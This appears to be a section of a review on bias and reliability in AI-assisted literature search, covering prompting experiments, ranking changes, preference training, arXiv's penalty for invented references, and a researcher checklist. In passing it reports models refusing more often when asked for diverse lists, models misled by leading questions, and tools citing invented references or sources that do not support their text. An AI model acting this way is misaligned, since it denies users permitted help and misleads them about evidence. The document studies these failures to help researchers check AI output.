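Telling models to ignore a bias has had limited success. One researcher told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to put relevance first, treat all authors neutrally, and not prefer men's papers or the more common gender in the list. This reduced gender bias only modestly and inconsistently. When most of the papers had women's names, the instruction increased the preference for the majority gender. An instruction to ignore prestige also had only a partial effect in the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues.

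He points out that removing authors' names is the most direct remedy for gender bias, though names can be useful for choosing references. The bias tended to shrink when the models were allowed to choose more papers, but not significantly, and some remained even when they chose 30 out of 48.

Asking for a more varied list has had stronger effects, at least for lists of people. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists and checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records. They then repeated the request for 100 leading experts, adding conditions such as a balance of men and women or fewer than 1,000 citations per person.

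Asking for a balanced or diverse list made the recommendations more varied in gender and ethnicity, but fewer of the names matched a physicist in the records. Asking only for women reduced accuracy the most. Some of the unmatched people may be real physicists who published elsewhere, so accuracy could have fallen less than it appears. Across all conditions, including the limit on citations, models refused more often and gave usable lists slightly less often.

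Espín-Noboa and Méndez also tested temperature and web search. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed the names from run to run but did not make the lists more diverse. A user who repeatedly regenerates a list may therefore see new names from much the same groups. They tested web search only on two Gemini models, where it reduced diversity. Combining web search with a request for diversity gave more diverse lists than search alone, but less diverse ones than the request alone.

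In a follow-up study, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models across six disciplines, varying the user's language, location and role. Location affected the diversity of the recommended scholars most. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists, while those that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists dominated by highly productive scholars. Adding a country to a prompt can therefore change which scholars are recommended without making the list fairer.

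These tests measured recommendations of people, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts that ask for little-cited or non-English papers. For non-English sources, the evidence is better for translation, which made keyword search competitive in Valentini and colleagues' test.

Neither extra context nor web search helped GPT-5.1 with dissenting work in the test by Liu and colleagues. Users who want opposing evidence will probably have to ask for it explicitly.

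### Changing the ranking or the index

Many search tools give extra weight to highly cited papers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested whether this helps software find the works that review papers cite. The researchers started with a ranking by similarity in meaning and combined it with a ranking by citation count, one by recency, or both. They tried many weights, and recall generally fell whichever they used.

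This suggests that a tool can stop ranking papers higher for being highly cited without missing more of what human authors cite, and it may even miss less. The result is weaker evidence about what authors prefer. Ranking by citation count alone can place famous papers above more relevant ones, which would lower recall even if authors slightly favoured famous papers among equally relevant ones. The test also never gave citations a negative weight, so it can't show what would happen if a tool favoured little-cited work.

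A test of such a tool would need a good measure of relevance, and human reference lists may be a poor one. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* used a language model to rate how closely cited papers matched the citing paper's topic.

| Source of the list | Average relevance, out of 100 | Papers rated 40 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 51.2 | 48.6% |
| Ranking by embeddings | 62.4 | 14.0% |

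A reranked list that shares few papers with the authors' list could therefore be more relevant to the topic. But *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) measured only topical relevance, which is close to what an embedding search is designed to find. Authors also cite papers for their methods or datasets, and those papers may be about other topics.

The same study found that human authors cited their direct collaborators, and those collaborators' co-authors, more often than the rerankers did. Ranking by meaning could therefore reduce this favouritism. However, these citations were no less relevant than the authors' other citations, so a tool that drops them may lose useful references.

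A wider index would help only with papers missing from the current one. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 70 of 195 studies, and 15 of the 125 it missed were not in its index. If those 15 had been indexed, and ranking and screening had excluded the same proportion of them as of the other indexed studies, Elicit would have found about 76. Better access to full text had a much larger effect in the Spanish plume test, where a library login nearly doubled Codex's recall.

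Even with a complete index and an even-handed ranking, a model would still favor some papers over others, and mixing models removes only part of the resulting concentration of citations. Alemohammad and colleagues mention an untested alternative, showing neglected papers more often. This would help little with papers that a model almost never picks, since doubling their appearances might add very few citations.

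### Training on people's preferences

Developers could instead train a model to choose differently. Ando and Harada (2026) tried a related idea in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. They then used about half of the 2,596 usable pairs to train five models with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the answer people preferred.

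On the remaining pairs, agreement with people rose by 11.8% for the smallest model, Llama 1B, which had started at the level of random guessing. It rose by 9.1% and 9.7% for two others and fell slightly for the other two. Agreement fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B, which had agreed with people most often before training. The highest agreement a model could reach is unclear because only one person judged each pair, and two people might often disagree.

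This experiment concerned which sentences need a citation, not which paper to cite, so it did not address popularity bias. The same method could train a model to choose between papers, but the result would depend on whose choices it learned from. Huang and colleagues trained ReCite's central model on examples built from human citations, which raised its score from 36% to 39%. That made it more like human authors, who are also biased towards famous work. To reduce that bias, developers could collect judgements from people who can't see citation counts, because seeing the counts affects their ratings.

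### Rules at arXiv and journals

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI-generated material without checking it. An invented reference counts as evidence that they didn't check. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a single offence leads to a one-year ban, but a moderator must first flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence. Authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

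Some researchers called the rule too strict. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the economist James Miller asked what an author should do about a citation in a language only a co-author can read. If authors respond by citing only what they can check themselves, the rule could discourage citations to non-English work.

Moderators can't check every reference by hand, especially as submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). Journals could use software, but it would raise many false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues matched references automatically, 1.54% were still unmatched before the final search in Google Scholar. That is several times the share of references they estimate were invented on arXiv or in biomedical journals in August 2025. A journal that rejected every unmatched reference would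 therefore mostly reject real works that databases cover badly, such as reports and articles from small local journals. A person has to check the flagged references before anyone is punished.

Alemohammad and colleagues removed the few invented references before they measured concentration, so neither a ban nor an automatic check would have changed their main result. An editor who checked any one of the bibliographies in the experiment would have found nothing wrong.

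### A checking procedure for researchers

1. Use a tool that searches, and ask a neutral question. Suggesting a wrong answer misled several models in Xiao and Yu's experiment.
2. Look up every title and compare the authors. A working link is not enough, as Linardon and colleagues' test showed.
3. Open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that a deep-research tool's listed sources may not support what it writes.
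4. Keep a real and relevant paper even if only one tool or one run found it. Requiring agreement would probably favour famous papers.
5. Search again with different terms, and look beyond the top results. Ranking caused most of Elicit's losses in Lau and Golder's test.
6. Search separately for recent papers that disagree. The work that models disputed in Liu and colleagues' test was older than the work human authors disputed.
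7. For an important claim, look for a less famous alternative yourself instead of asking a second model. The models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment tended to ignore the same papers.
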